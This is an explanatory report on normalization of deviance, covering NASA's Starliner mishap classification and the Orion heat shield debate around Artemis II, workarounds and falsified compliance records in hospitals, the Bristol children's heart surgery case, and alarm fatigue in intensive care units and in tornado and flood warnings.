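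An independent team investigated from February to November 2025. NASA published its report on February 19, 2026, and classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Challenger and Columbia are in the same category, according to Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters* (2026). The report described schedule pressure, and it also found an erosion of trust between NASA and Boeing, according to Central Florida Public Media (2026). The Space Review quotes Isaacman as saying that "the most troubling failure revealed by this investigation is not hardware" but decision-making and leadership. Boeing said it had made substantial progress on the technical problems and changed its culture, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*.

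The classification came 20 months after the flight and only after a change of administrator. Isaacman was criticizing other people's decisions, which is easier than criticizing one's own. The Board had wanted to stop managers from deciding what counted as an anomaly, so that the decision would not depend on who was in charge.

NASA's inspector general reported in mid-2026 that the agency did not know when Starliner would be certified to carry people. Howell (2026), in *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*, adds that NASA would have to buy more crew flights by 2030. In September the agency announced another flight without a crew, planned for December or January (CBS News, *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight*, 2026). Astronauts will not fly on Starliner before 2028, and the upgrades and certification will cost NASA another $359 million, according to Fortune's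 *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

### The damage to Orion's heat shield

NASA's Orion capsule carries astronauts around the Moon. Its heat shield is made of Avcoat, a resin that chars and wears away during reentry, taking heat with it. For a 2014 test flight, workers injected the Avcoat by hand into a honeycomb, as on the Apollo capsules. NASA then switched to 186 molded blocks, which were easier to make and inspect (Marín 2026, *Artemisa II*).

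The first Orion with the new heat shield flew around the Moon without a crew on the Artemis I mission and landed in December 2022. The shield should have worn away gradually, but pieces had broken off in 103 places, some leaving holes more than an inch deep. NASA's *Analysis Confirms Successful Artemis I Moon Mission, Reviews Continue* nevertheless announced that the flight had proved the spacecraft ready to carry astronauts. *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (NASA OIG, 2024), a report by the inspector general, made pictures of the damage public in May 2024. It also described unexpected melting of the bolts holding the capsule to the module behind it, and 24 faults in the power system.

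After more than a year of work, NASA's engineers concluded that gas had built up inside the Avcoat because the blocks were not porous enough to let it out. Artemis I had used a skip entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises and descends again. Pressure from gas that formed during the first heating cracked the charred layer.

By then the shield for the crewed mission, Artemis II, was already on its capsule. Replacing it would have delayed the flight by more than a year, according to *‘It’s 13 minutes of things that have to go right’* (Gioino, 2026). NASA kept the shield and chose a steeper path with a less pronounced skip, which Marín reports would cut exposure to high temperatures from 20 minutes to 13. The change also reduced how far the capsule could travel through the atmosphere by more than 60 percent, leaving less room to avoid bad weather at the landing site.

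### Camarda's objections and NASA's case

Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who flew on the first mission after Columbia, was the best-known critic. His technical objection was that NASA could not predict when pieces of the shield would break off. Its Crack Indicator Tool estimated when a crack might start, based on tests of flat samples four to six inches wide, but it did not model how cracks spread across a curved shield 16.5 feet wide. Camarda compared this with the O-ring calculation before Challenger, which had left out how the joint opened. He argued that NASA could not call its estimates cautious if they omitted the kind of failure that worried it.

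Camarda also doubted that the new path would help. A chart by the NASA Engineering and Safety Center showed that 40 to 45 percent of the medium and large pieces had come off during the first heating, before the capsule rose again. The Artemis II shield was even less permeable than the first, which made it more likely to crack, according to NASA's own explanation. He wanted NASA to try the new path without a crew first.

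His account includes two earlier warnings. After the 2014 flight, engineers filed a dissenting opinion against giving up the honeycomb, and program leaders dismissed it. In a 2019 laboratory test, Avcoat cracked and shed pieces. When Camarda raised this test at a meeting in January 2026, NASA's associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, replied, "Hindsight is 20/20." The engineers had objected before the blocks flew, although hindsight bias may explain why the test result now stands out.

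Some of NASA's defenders had started out skeptical. Paul Hill, a former director of mission operations, chaired an independent review of the engineers' explanation. He told Stahl (2026), in *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*, that he had expected to reject the plan but found that the engineers "had a better story". His team took weeks to understand the problem, and he thought the critics lacked information. Francesco Panerai, a heat-protection researcher at the University of Illinois, also accepted the explanation and said he would fly on the mission. Kshatriya cited data from Artemis I, ground tests and engineering models.

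The two sides disagree about how open the process was. *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026) reports that Isaacman declared "full confidence" after briefings and a half-day review with outside experts. Camarda, who attended the January meeting, writes that Isaacman opened it by declaring the decision final. Camarda says he had one day to read the documents and no chance to present his case. He also alleges that the leader of the independent review ruled out dissenting opinions in its report. NASA redacted almost all of that report, so outsiders could not check its reasoning. If critics lacked information, as Hill argued, NASA was partly responsible.

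The Space Review's *Normalization of deviance*, published before the flight, argued that NASA was accepting a departure from its own standard by avoiding the conditions that damaged the shield instead of fixing it. This fits the first step in Vaughan's sequence, because the shield was not designed to lose pieces and NASA officially accepted that it might. But NASA had also found a probable cause, changed the flight path in response, and begun work on a different shield for later missions.

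### What the landing showed

Artemis II landed safely in the Pacific on April 10, 2026, with four astronauts aboard. After the first inspections, NASA (2026) reported that the heat shield had lost much less charred material than on Artemis I, which was consistent with its ground tests. In October, NASA confirmed that the shield had performed as expected. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports a final count of nine damaged places. Inspectors also found no erosion around the bolts, which NASA had modified.

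| Who | Prediction before the landing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Howard Hu, NASA's Orion manager | Some loss of material, but less than on Artemis I | 9 places, compared with 103 |
| Camarda | Little effect from the new path | About one-tenth as much cracking and loss |
| Ed Pope, a heat shield engineer | Probable success, with a 1 in 5 to 1 in 50 risk of shield failure | Safe landing |
| The Space Review | Certain cracking, but probably no catastrophe | Much less cracking and a safe landing |

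Hu made his prediction in National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, and Pope made his in Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*. The safe landing does little to show whether NASA or Pope was right, because even under Pope's highest risk estimate, four flights out of five would have ended well.

The damage count is better evidence, because NASA expected the new path to matter and Camarda expected it to have little effect. The number of damaged places fell by 91 percent, even though the second shield was less permeable and should have cracked more on the old path. Shields may vary a good deal, and Hu had not said how large the improvement would be. Still, the result strongly supports NASA's view, and Camarda was wrong about the effect of the path.

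His point about timing remains unanswered. If the new path had prevented only the losses after the first heating, many of the larger pieces should still have come off. Marín reports that the new path reduced both peaks of heating, which might explain the difference. However, Scientific American described the path as putting more stress on the shield for less time. Aircraft filmed the reentry, and the images may show when the remaining pieces broke away.

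It would be outcome bias to judge the decision to carry a crew by how the flight ended. A flight without a crew could have tested the new path without risking four lives, but it would have cost money and caused a long delay. Whether the test would have been worth it depends on how large the risk looked beforehand, and Camarda may still have been right that NASA's tools could not estimate that risk well. Technicians are comparing laser scans from before and after the flight to measure how much of the shield wore away. This will help show how much protection remained, which can't be determined from the number of damaged places.

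NASA plans to use more permeable Avcoat from Artemis III onward, which should prevent the heat shield losses and restore most of the capsule's range, according to Ars Technica's *It turns out that Orion's much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026). NASA has not accepted nine damaged places as a new standard, which is the clearest difference from the O-rings, where each safe flight helped justify flying the same joint again.

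### Recurrence against reform

NASA still misses or dismisses early warnings. It accepted the wrong explanation for water in a helmet, flew a crew on Starliner without finding out why thrusters had failed, and overlooked a cracked sample of Avcoat, Orion's heat shield material. Investigators found these warnings by looking back after a later problem, so nobody knows how many similar ones NASA handled well.

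NASA's response to serious problems short of disaster seems to have improved since Columbia. It grounded the shuttle after the foam loss of 2005, suspended spacewalks over a film of water in a helmet, brought Starliner home without its crew, and spent more than a year studying Orion's heat shield before flying the capsule again. But NASA had also acted on at least one such warning before Columbia, when it changed the material of a booster's nose cap after debris damaged Atlantis in 1988. Production pressure also still mattered. The agency took the most cautious option with Starliner, when another capsule was available, but not with Orion, when a new shield would have meant a long delay.

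The reforms after Columbia account for only part of this. The Engineering and Safety Center produced the chart that Camarda used against NASA's explanation, and inspection in orbit gave managers evidence that Columbia's managers had declined to seek. But the inspector general, whose office is older than the reforms, published the pictures of Orion's shield. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside group that Congress set up after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, also predates the reforms. Its chair, the former astronaut Susan Helms, was one of the seven who wrote the harsh statement in 2005. She told a meeting in 2026 that the new leadership had begun to "turn around the culture" by acknowledging the failures on Starliner. If she is right, NASA's culture still depended heavily on its administrator 23 years after Columbia. Hill, who also sits on the panel, called the condition of Orion's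 shield "highly satisfying", but his praise is not independent confirmation because he chaired the review that supported flying the shield.

Starliner will provide a more direct test. In February 2026, Isaacman promised that NASA would not fly another crew on it "until technical causes are understood and corrected". Nobody yet knew the root cause of the thruster failures. If the next uncrewed flight goes well while the cause remains unknown, NASA will have to decide whether to keep that promise or treat the successful flight as sufficient reason to fly a crew.

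## Observed departures from procedure in hospitals

In hospitals, researchers can watch people depart from procedure many times a day, usually without harming anyone. The investigators of Challenger and Texas City had to start from a disaster and work backward. But many hospital studies look at only one point in time, so they are better at showing how common a departure is than how it became acceptable, and few of them measure harm.

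### Why clinicians break rules

The medical ethicist Banja (2010), in *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery*, argued that clinicians who break rules almost never mean harm. He gave seven reasons why they break rules or why the violations continue. Clinicians may find a rule pointless or slow, or not know it or its purpose, or new equipment may disrupt their routine. Some break a rule to benefit a patient, while others think it exists for less trustworthy people. Colleagues who notice are afraid to object, and managers soften bad news before passing it upward.

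These reasons can combine. To prevent drug theft, one hospital required a second nurse in its newborn unit to watch whenever a colleague threw away leftover medicine, and then enter a password to confirm it. The nurses were busy and resented the suspicion, so they shared their passwords, which defeated the purpose of the rule.

Another of Banja's examples shows how newcomers learn what a group tolerates. A medical student saw a surgeon touch his face mask with the tip of an instrument, freeze for a few seconds, and carry on operating. Five minutes later he did it again. A nurse told the student afterwards that it was "no big deal" because the patient would get antibiotics. The patient recovered, so the outcome gave no evidence that she was wrong. In a worse case, an anesthesiologist failed to restart a ventilator after an X-ray. Someone had already disabled the warning alarms, and the patient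 died.

Clinicians told Banja some of these stories, and he came across the ventilator case as an expert witness. The examples therefore show how people justify breaking a rule, but not how often each reason applies. Banja, unlike Vaughan, uses "deviance" mostly to mean breaking a known rule.

### Working around the barcode

Many hospitals use barcodes to prevent medication errors. A nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and a computer warns the nurse if they do not match. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how staff at five American hospitals used these systems. They watched nurses at two of the hospitals, interviewed staff, attended meetings, and analyzed a month of computer records from four hospitals.

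Researchers found 15 kinds of workaround to barcode systems for giving medicines. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes or carts, or wore them on their sleeves. The computer accepts a scanned copy, but the scan does not confirm that the right patient is in the bed. Other nurses carried medicines for several patients at once, or left the computer in the hallway, where they could not see its warnings.

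Koppel and colleagues linked these workarounds to 31 probable causes. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries died, and some computer carts did not fit into the rooms. On some medicines, a label reminding nurses to scan the barcode covered the barcode.

Nurses overrode the barcode system for 10.3 percent of about 308,000 recorded medication doses and for 4.2 percent of patient identifications. In more than three quarters of the medication overrides, the only reason given was that the barcode would not scan. These figures do not measure how common workarounds were, because a nurse with a broken scanner who carefully reads the wristband appears in the records as an override, while one who scans a copy of its barcode on the doorframe does not.

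The researchers defined a workaround by comparing what staff did with hospital policy. They acknowledge that hospitals may have adopted some former workarounds as "best practices", which the study would have missed. It could therefore have overlooked departures that had become completely normal. The researchers also did not measure harm to patients. *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021), from the newsletter Patient Safety Solutions, describes an observational study from that year that found the problems still widespread.

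### Measured and recorded compliance

Staff also behave differently when they know someone is watching. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, compared open and secret observation at a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. The secret observers, mostly medical students, memorized what they saw in a simple code. The researchers matched 3,047 pairs of observations by occupation, department, location and time. Staff cleaned their hands on 78 percent of required occasions under open observation and 55 percent under secret observation.

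Nurses complied more often than physicians under open observation (84 versus 68 percent), but slightly less often under secret observation (54 versus 57 percent). A manager who relied on open observation could have sent extra training to the wrong people. In outpatient clinics, compliance was 65 percent when staff knew about the observer and 24 percent when they did not.

The students may have judged or remembered events differently from the open observers, who were mostly nurses, although both groups had the same training. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, a study in São Paulo, avoids that problem by using electronic sensors. In one phase, the sensors recorded 71 percent compliance when human observers were present, while the observers themselves recorded 65 percent. With no human observer present, the sensors recorded 40 percent. American expert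 guidance from 2022, *Strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene*, advises against using open observation to measure compliance in routine care.

Written records can be even less accurate. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist asks the team to pause before anesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 45 gynecological operations in Copenhagen with the patients' records. The records showed staff completing 89 percent of the checklist items, but the video showed 47 percent. Staff skipped the final pause in nine operations, yet the records showed it in 93 percent of cases.

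The researchers counted an item as complete only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so a silent check counted as missed, which may exaggerate the difference. But the staff had agreed to the filming, and knowing about the cameras probably made them more careful. In another hospital study, *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, 93 percent of patients' charts contained the checklist form, but only 22 percent of the forms were complete.

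These results show that deviation is common, but they only partly fit normalization. Someone who cleans their hands when an observer is present still knows the standard and expects others to care about it, whereas the Challenger engineers had officially changed their standard. A checklist ticked without doing the checks is closer to the aircraft mechanic's signature Dekker described, which meant only that the job was finished. Such a checklist also gives managers a false picture of everyday work.

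### Fixing a problem without reporting it

Hewitt and Chreim (2015), in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, interviewed 40 people in one department of a teaching hospital in Ontario, Canada, about what staff did when they found safety problems they could solve themselves. Most fixed the problem and told nobody. One nurse said that if staff reported every wrong bag of fluid that someone picked up and put back, "we would drown in paperwork".

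Some unreported problems had reached patients. In one case, a patient received fast-acting insulin instead of long-acting insulin. The team noticed early and checked the patient's blood sugar, and a resident said the mistake did not need a report because everything was fine. Other problems were so frequent that staff no longer considered them reportable. Requests for X-rays and scans often got lost, which delayed treatment, so staff delivered them by hand.

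The interviews explain people's reasoning but cannot show what share of problems went unreported. Repeatedly fixing problems also takes time. Hewitt and Chreim note that *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) estimated that staff lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to failures the hospital could have removed.

*What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, another interview study, includes an account that comes closer to showing normalization as it happens. A clinician found a hospital's process for obtaining blood for transfusion looser than elsewhere and said that, after a while, people there "just accept" it. A colleague told this story after a safety incident, so hindsight may have shaped it. But it suggests that hospitals should ask new staff what seems strange before they get used to it.

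### Why patients' recoveries teach so little

A clinician who skips a precaution seldom finds out whether it mattered. An infection may appear days later, after several people have touched the patient, and seriously ill patients sometimes get worse whatever the staff do. The harm is also rare. Wu and colleagues report that a hand hygiene campaign at the Kaohsiung hospital reduced infections acquired during care from 3.7 to 3.1 percent. This is valuable for a hospital, but it is a difference of about one infection per 170 patients, which no doctor could detect by remembering individual cases.

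Collecting results from many patients makes the effect easier to see, but people can still explain bad results away, as they did with children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England.

### Children's heart surgery at Bristol

Staff at Bristol performed heart surgery on 1,827 children between 1984 and 1995, and most of the children survived, according to Hansard (2001). The public inquiry concentrated on open-heart surgery for babies under one. The BRI Inquiry's *Final Report* (2001) estimates that 30 to 35 more of these babies died from 1991 to 1995 than would have died at a typical English unit. Their death rate was probably double the national rate.

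The table gives figures for most years from the BRI Inquiry's *Chronology of Key Events Relevant to and Including Expression of Concerns*.

| Year | Open-heart operations on babies under one | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 1987 | 25 | 7 | 28% |
| 1988 | 29 | 11 | 38% |
| 1989/90 | 40 | 15 | 38% |
| 1990 | 39 | 5 | 13% |
| 1991 | 46 | 14 | 30% |
| 1993 | 53 | 8 | 15% |
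| 1994 | 50 | 14 | 28% |

The clinicians collected these figures themselves and could compare them with national ones. They expected results to improve with experience, which they called a "learning curve", and the good results of 1990 seemed to confirm this. But five deaths in 39 operations are compatible with an underlying death rate from about 4 to 27 percent, so one good year was little evidence of improvement. Some clinicians also argued that Bristol's patients were sicker. The inquiry rejected that explanation and found considerable evidence of worse results even without the two riskiest groups of operations.

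Stephen Bolsin, an anesthesiologist, began to worry soon after he arrived in 1988. He wrote to the chief executive in 1990 and spent years collecting data and showing it to colleagues. His minutes of a 1991 meeting recorded a sense that results had "been reaching crisis proportions", and he was later told not to take minutes again. In January 1995 a professor of cardiac surgery tried to stop one more operation, but it went ahead. The hospital formally suspended the surgery later that year.

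The BRI Inquiry's *Final Report* records that two outside specialists who reviewed the service in 1995 also had trouble explaining the deaths, writing that it was "not possible to determine the cause of these poor results". The surgeons could therefore know that their results were bad without knowing what to change. That was a reason to stop and investigate, but they continued, hoping that a new surgeon and a single site for the service would solve the problem.

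Bristol is better evidence than most disasters because the inquiry could compare it with similar units. Its death rate was roughly double that elsewhere in five of the seven years from 1988 to 1994, which is hard to put down to chance, even though some unit always has the worst results. But the case does not closely follow Vaughan's sequence. There were no agreed standards of care for the clinicians to loosen, and the inquiry found "a failure to progress" more than a clear decline. Other hospitals improved while Bristol stayed much the same, and its staff came to accept results that had become poor by comparison.

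The inquiry admitted that much of its judgment depended on hindsight. It made an exception for poor teamwork, because people at the time already knew that such surgery required good teamwork.

### When following the rule is worse

Some departures protect patients. A nurse may give an urgent drug before scanning it, or skip scanning a wristband to avoid waking the patient. Taking a scanner into an infectious patient's room can contaminate the scanner, and covering it with a plastic bag may stop it from working. Koppel and colleagues conclude that workarounds can be helpful, neutral or dangerous, and that more rules may not reduce them.

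Good intentions are not enough to distinguish helpful workarounds from harmful ones. Banja describes a technician who tore the fingertip off her glove to feel babies' veins and spare them repeated needle sticks. She stopped only after three confrontations with her supervisor. Her reason was sensible, but she had given up a protection against infection. A more useful test is whether the workaround still serves the rule's purpose. Checking a patient's name by eye keeps some protection against treating the wrong person, whereas scanning a barcode on a doorframe keeps almost none.

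Strict enforcement can also hide danger by discouraging people from reporting it, just as fear of punishment kept people from reporting near collisions in the air. Banja still thinks reckless behavior may deserve punishment. Before assigning blame, he would ask whether the person knew the rule, whether most colleagues ignored it, and whether the rule was necessary.

### Evidence on remedies

Banja recommends training staff to confront colleagues and protecting those who do. He cites a study of more than 1,700 health workers, which found that confronting people about problems such as rule-breaking was "between difficult and impossible". He also cites a claim that just telling problem employees about their behavior often works, but gives no figures. *Out of this world*, a recent commentary on surgery and NASA, recommends team briefings and clear, assertive communication to counter steep hierarchies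 in operating rooms. But Bolsin spoke up repeatedly at Bristol, so encouraging staff to speak up is of limited use unless someone has to respond.

Martha's Rule, a newer English measure, is meant to ensure that families and staff who are worried about a patient can get a rapid review by a critical care team. It is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after her family had repeatedly warned that she was getting worse. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if staff had moved her to intensive care earlier. Wiig, Calderwood and O'Hara (2024), in *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, argue that hospitals should also look for patterns in complaints. Families in the Morecambe Bay maternity scandal were often told that theirs was an isolated case.

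Wiig and colleagues cite evidence that patients' online comments are associated with death, infection and readmission rates. These associations suggest that comments could help identify hospitals to investigate, but not that collecting them prevents harm. Their article is an opinion paper and gives no results for Martha's Rule.

The case for near-miss reporting has a similar gap. *Near Misses as Signals of System Vulnerability in Thoracic Surgery* (Magouliotis, Androutsopoulou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 sources and recommends treating near misses as data for improving care. But it does not formally assess the quality of the studies, and it finds that the lack of standard reporting limits estimates of how often near misses happen. Hewitt and Chreim cite a criticism that reports of common events, such as patients' falls, add little to what a hospital already knows, although other researchers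 want more of these reports.

Checklists have had more testing, with mixed results. Møller and colleagues cite several studies in which deaths and complications fell after hospitals introduced the surgical checklist, and others that found no benefit. The results may differ because some hospitals used the checklist more fully than others. In a study by van Klei and colleagues, completed checklists were associated with lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.44, 95 percent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.70), but incomplete ones were not (1.09, interval 0.78 to 1.52). Completing the checklist may not have caused all of the difference, because emergencies are more dangerous and also leave less time to complete it.

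Redesigning equipment avoids having to persuade people to follow an awkward rule. Koppel and colleagues report that changes to the barcode systems and hospital policies reduced several workarounds, though they do not say by how much. The systems were worth improving because, in one year at four of the hospitals, 23,828 warnings of a mismatched drug or patient apparently led staff to change what they were about to do. The researchers did not count how many of those mistakes would have harmed someone.

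## Alarm fatigue and response to repeated warnings

Alarm fatigue can come from habituation, a weakening reaction to a repeated stimulus, as when people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. It can also occur when people notice an alarm but discount it because they reason that it is probably false.

In Carnation, Washington, a siren meant to warn of a dam failure repeatedly sounded by mistake. A resident who had stopped trusting the siren told Nautilus that another alarm would still have given her a "rush of panic", but that she would have waited to find out whether it was real.

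Habituation and distrust make normalization of deviance more likely, because people who no longer notice or believe an alarm have little reason to object when colleagues ignore it. But neither reaction is itself normalization. That happens when, for example, a hospital ward's rule is to check the patient after every alarm, but staff come to regard silencing alarms from the desk as good enough.

### Why most alarms for rare events are false

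Suppose a heart monitor is designed to detect an emergency that happens in one of every 1,000 hours. It detects 99 percent of emergencies and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the other hours. Over 100,000 hours, it would detect 99 of 100 emergencies and give 4,995 false alarms, so 98 percent of its alarms would be false. Emergencies are so rare that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones.

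The monitor's makers could require stronger evidence before the alarm sounds. The table shows what would happen if the monitor's readings followed two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for emergencies and one for ordinary hours.

| Threshold | Emergencies missed, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 4,995 | 98% |
| Medium | 5 | 999 | 91% |
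| High | 19 | 100 | 55% |

The high threshold removes nearly all the false alarms but misses 19 emergencies instead of one. To reduce both kinds of error, manufacturers would need a monitor that distinguishes emergencies from ordinary hours more clearly. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, manufacturers deliberately choose settings that produce many false alarms.

At the low threshold, any one alarm would probably be false, but staff would still be wrong to ignore it. They would have to check about 51 alarms to find one emergency, which would take less than an hour at a minute each. Staff who already know the error rates learn nothing from another false alarm, so a long run of false alarms is no reason to respond more slowly to the next alarm.

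The US National Weather Service appears to have raised its threshold for tornado warnings in 2012, after a deadly tornado in Joplin, Missouri, led to calls for fewer false alarms. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) found that false alarms then became less common. But between 2011 and 2016, the share of tornadoes with a warning beforehand fell from 70 to 50 percent, and the share with no warning at all rose from 21 to 36 percent.

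Forecasters' skill at telling tornadoes from other storms had not changed. Brooks and Correia calculate that when about 75 percent of warnings are false, lowering that share by one percentage point reduces detection by about two points. Most of the decline in detection involved weak tornadoes, which limits the harm. In the early 1990s, forecasters' skill had improved, probably because of new radars.

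### Alarms in intensive care

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm for 31 days in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent on-screen messages. The 381,560 audible alarms came to 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

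Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm problems and found that 88.8 percent were false. One patient, whose heart signal was too weak for the monitor to read properly, produced 45 percent of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 percent of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Many true alarms needed no treatment either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, the monitors correctly detected 168 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, an abnormally fast heart rhythm. Guidelines advise against drug treatment for episodes shorter than 30 seconds, and only 12 lasted 30 seconds or more. All 12 were life-threatening and occurred in six patients. Five of the six died, including three who had do-not-resuscitate orders.

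Staff could have prevented some of the alarms without missing more emergencies. One patient with a known irregular heartbeat had a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. Staff also left the monitor's pacemaker setting off for two-thirds of the patients with pacemakers, which caused more false alarms.

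Other studies report very different figures, partly because they count different things. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research in which only 15.3 percent of alarms were false. *Joint Commission issues alert on medical device alarm safety*, from Becker's ASC, reports an estimate that 85 to 99 percent of alarms need no clinical intervention. An accurate alarm needs no intervention if the problem passes within seconds.

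Changing an alarm's settings can be normalization of deviance or a sensible correction. The San Francisco hospital had chosen an audible alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, although the manufacturer's default was a silent message. The alarm sounded 4,361 times. Of these alarms, 95 percent were false, and none accompanied a cardiac or respiratory arrest. But they came from only 99 patients, so the absence of arrests rules out only a risk above about 3 percent per patient. Guidelines say that the rhythm needs no treatment, which is a better reason to silence the alarm. If staff silenced it only because nothing bad had happened yet, they would be loosening a standard without adequate evidence.

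### Slower responses and harm to patients

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when, in the previous two hours, a patient's monitor had given more alarms that needed no action. Alarm fatigue would produce this result, but a nurse may also respond slowly because she has just checked the patient several times and knows why the alarm keeps sounding, or because she is busy with a difficult patient.

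*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. If alarm fatigue builds up over months, nurses who work more days should have more of it. However, the survey was small and relied on nurses' own descriptions, and fatigue could also build up within a single shift. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue.

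The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, according to the patient-safety organization ECRI. Eighty resulted in death and 13 in permanent loss of function. According to Becker's ASC, a Food and Drug Administration database held reports of 566 alarm-related deaths from January 2005 to June 2010. Hospitals underreport such events, so the true number may be higher. But alarm fatigue did not necessarily cause all of these deaths, because a disconnected sensor or a wrong setting can also keep staff from getting a warning.

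In a widely publicized 2010 case, a monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a patient's heart stopped, and nobody on the unit recalled hearing them. Drew and colleagues report that federal investigators partly blamed alarm fatigue. The staff's accounts fit habituation better than a reasoned decision to discount the alarms, although staff under investigation also have a motive to say they heard nothing.

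Training can improve responses somewhat. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* compared intensive care nurses' responses before and after a manual was introduced. A response counted as effective if the nurse checked the alarm and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Effective responses rose from 38.9 to 46.9 percent, so nurses still silenced, delayed or ignored more than half the alarms without dealing with the cause.

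It remains uncertain whether such changes help patients. The San Francisco units had only six patients with sustained ventricular tachycardia in a month, so a trial would have to cover many units or last for years to detect a difference in deaths. It would also have to count the emergencies that staff missed, since a hospital can easily reduce alarms by turning them off.

### False tornado warnings

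About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false, meaning that nobody observes a tornado in the area while the warning is in force. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) analyzed tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to find out whether false warnings make people less safe. After adjusting for other factors, they found that tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more when an area's share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher.

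Simmons and Sutter also estimated that longer notice before a tornado reduces casualties by about as much as fewer false alarms do. They concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives just by trading missed tornadoes for false alarms, or the reverse. Their conclusion makes it doubtful that the higher threshold of 2012 was an improvement. However, Simmons later told The Christian Science Monitor that reducing false alarms had merit (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*).

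Casualty figures do not show whether people ignored the warnings, so Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 weather events for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*. In counties where the share of false warnings was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone took any protective action were about 18 percent lower. But the response rate was only 11 percent, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result.

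Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such relationship in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. In one pair of surveys, when the share of false warnings was ten percentage points higher, the odds of acting were anywhere from 3 percent lower to 15 percent higher. Chance alone does not easily explain the difference from Trainor's result.

Neither survey supports the usual "cry wolf" explanation, that people ignore warnings because they have noticed that most are false. In both, people's impressions of how many warnings were false had little or no connection with the actual share. People in the Southeast guessed 39 percent, when the average for their counties was about 87 percent. Trainor and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to act on a warning, and Lim and colleagues found that they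 were slightly more likely to act.

Some studies support the explanation. *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties* (Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima, 2025) describes an American survey by Ripberger and colleagues. People in areas with more false warnings thought false alarms were more common. Those who thought so trusted the Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less willing to act on warnings. However, the survey asked what people intended to do in the future, not what they had done.

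Research on floods in Japan is also divided. Kotani and colleagues found that in the 2018 floods, areas where false alarms were more common had more deaths, injuries and property losses. Their sample had 127 municipalities, but they had false-alarm figures for only four prefectures, taken from the same floods, so the evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi (2025), in *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, surveyed 419 people after a tropical storm and found that their impressions of false alarms had no significant effect on the protective actions they took. Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, surveyed 997 people in another region and found that those who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate.

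Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, used location data from 17 million mobile devices to study responses to more than 3,000 alerts, so their results don't rely on people's memories. People moved quickly to shelter at first, but an earlier version of the study, *Civil response to government alerts declines during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, reports that this response weakened over time. This is good evidence that people can respond less to repeated warnings, but it does not show that false alarms caused the decline. People may also have grown tired or learned which alerts mattered to them.

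### What could reconcile the tornado results

A small change in behavior could cause a large change in deaths. Suppose a tornado kills only people who do not take shelter, and false alarms reduce the share who do from 90 to 88 percent. The share who do not would rise from 10 to 12 percent, increasing deaths by a fifth, but a survey of 800 people could easily miss a two-point difference. This explanation works only if most people take shelter. If only half did to begin with, that share would have to fall to 40 percent for deaths to rise by a fifth, and a survey should detect a drop that large.

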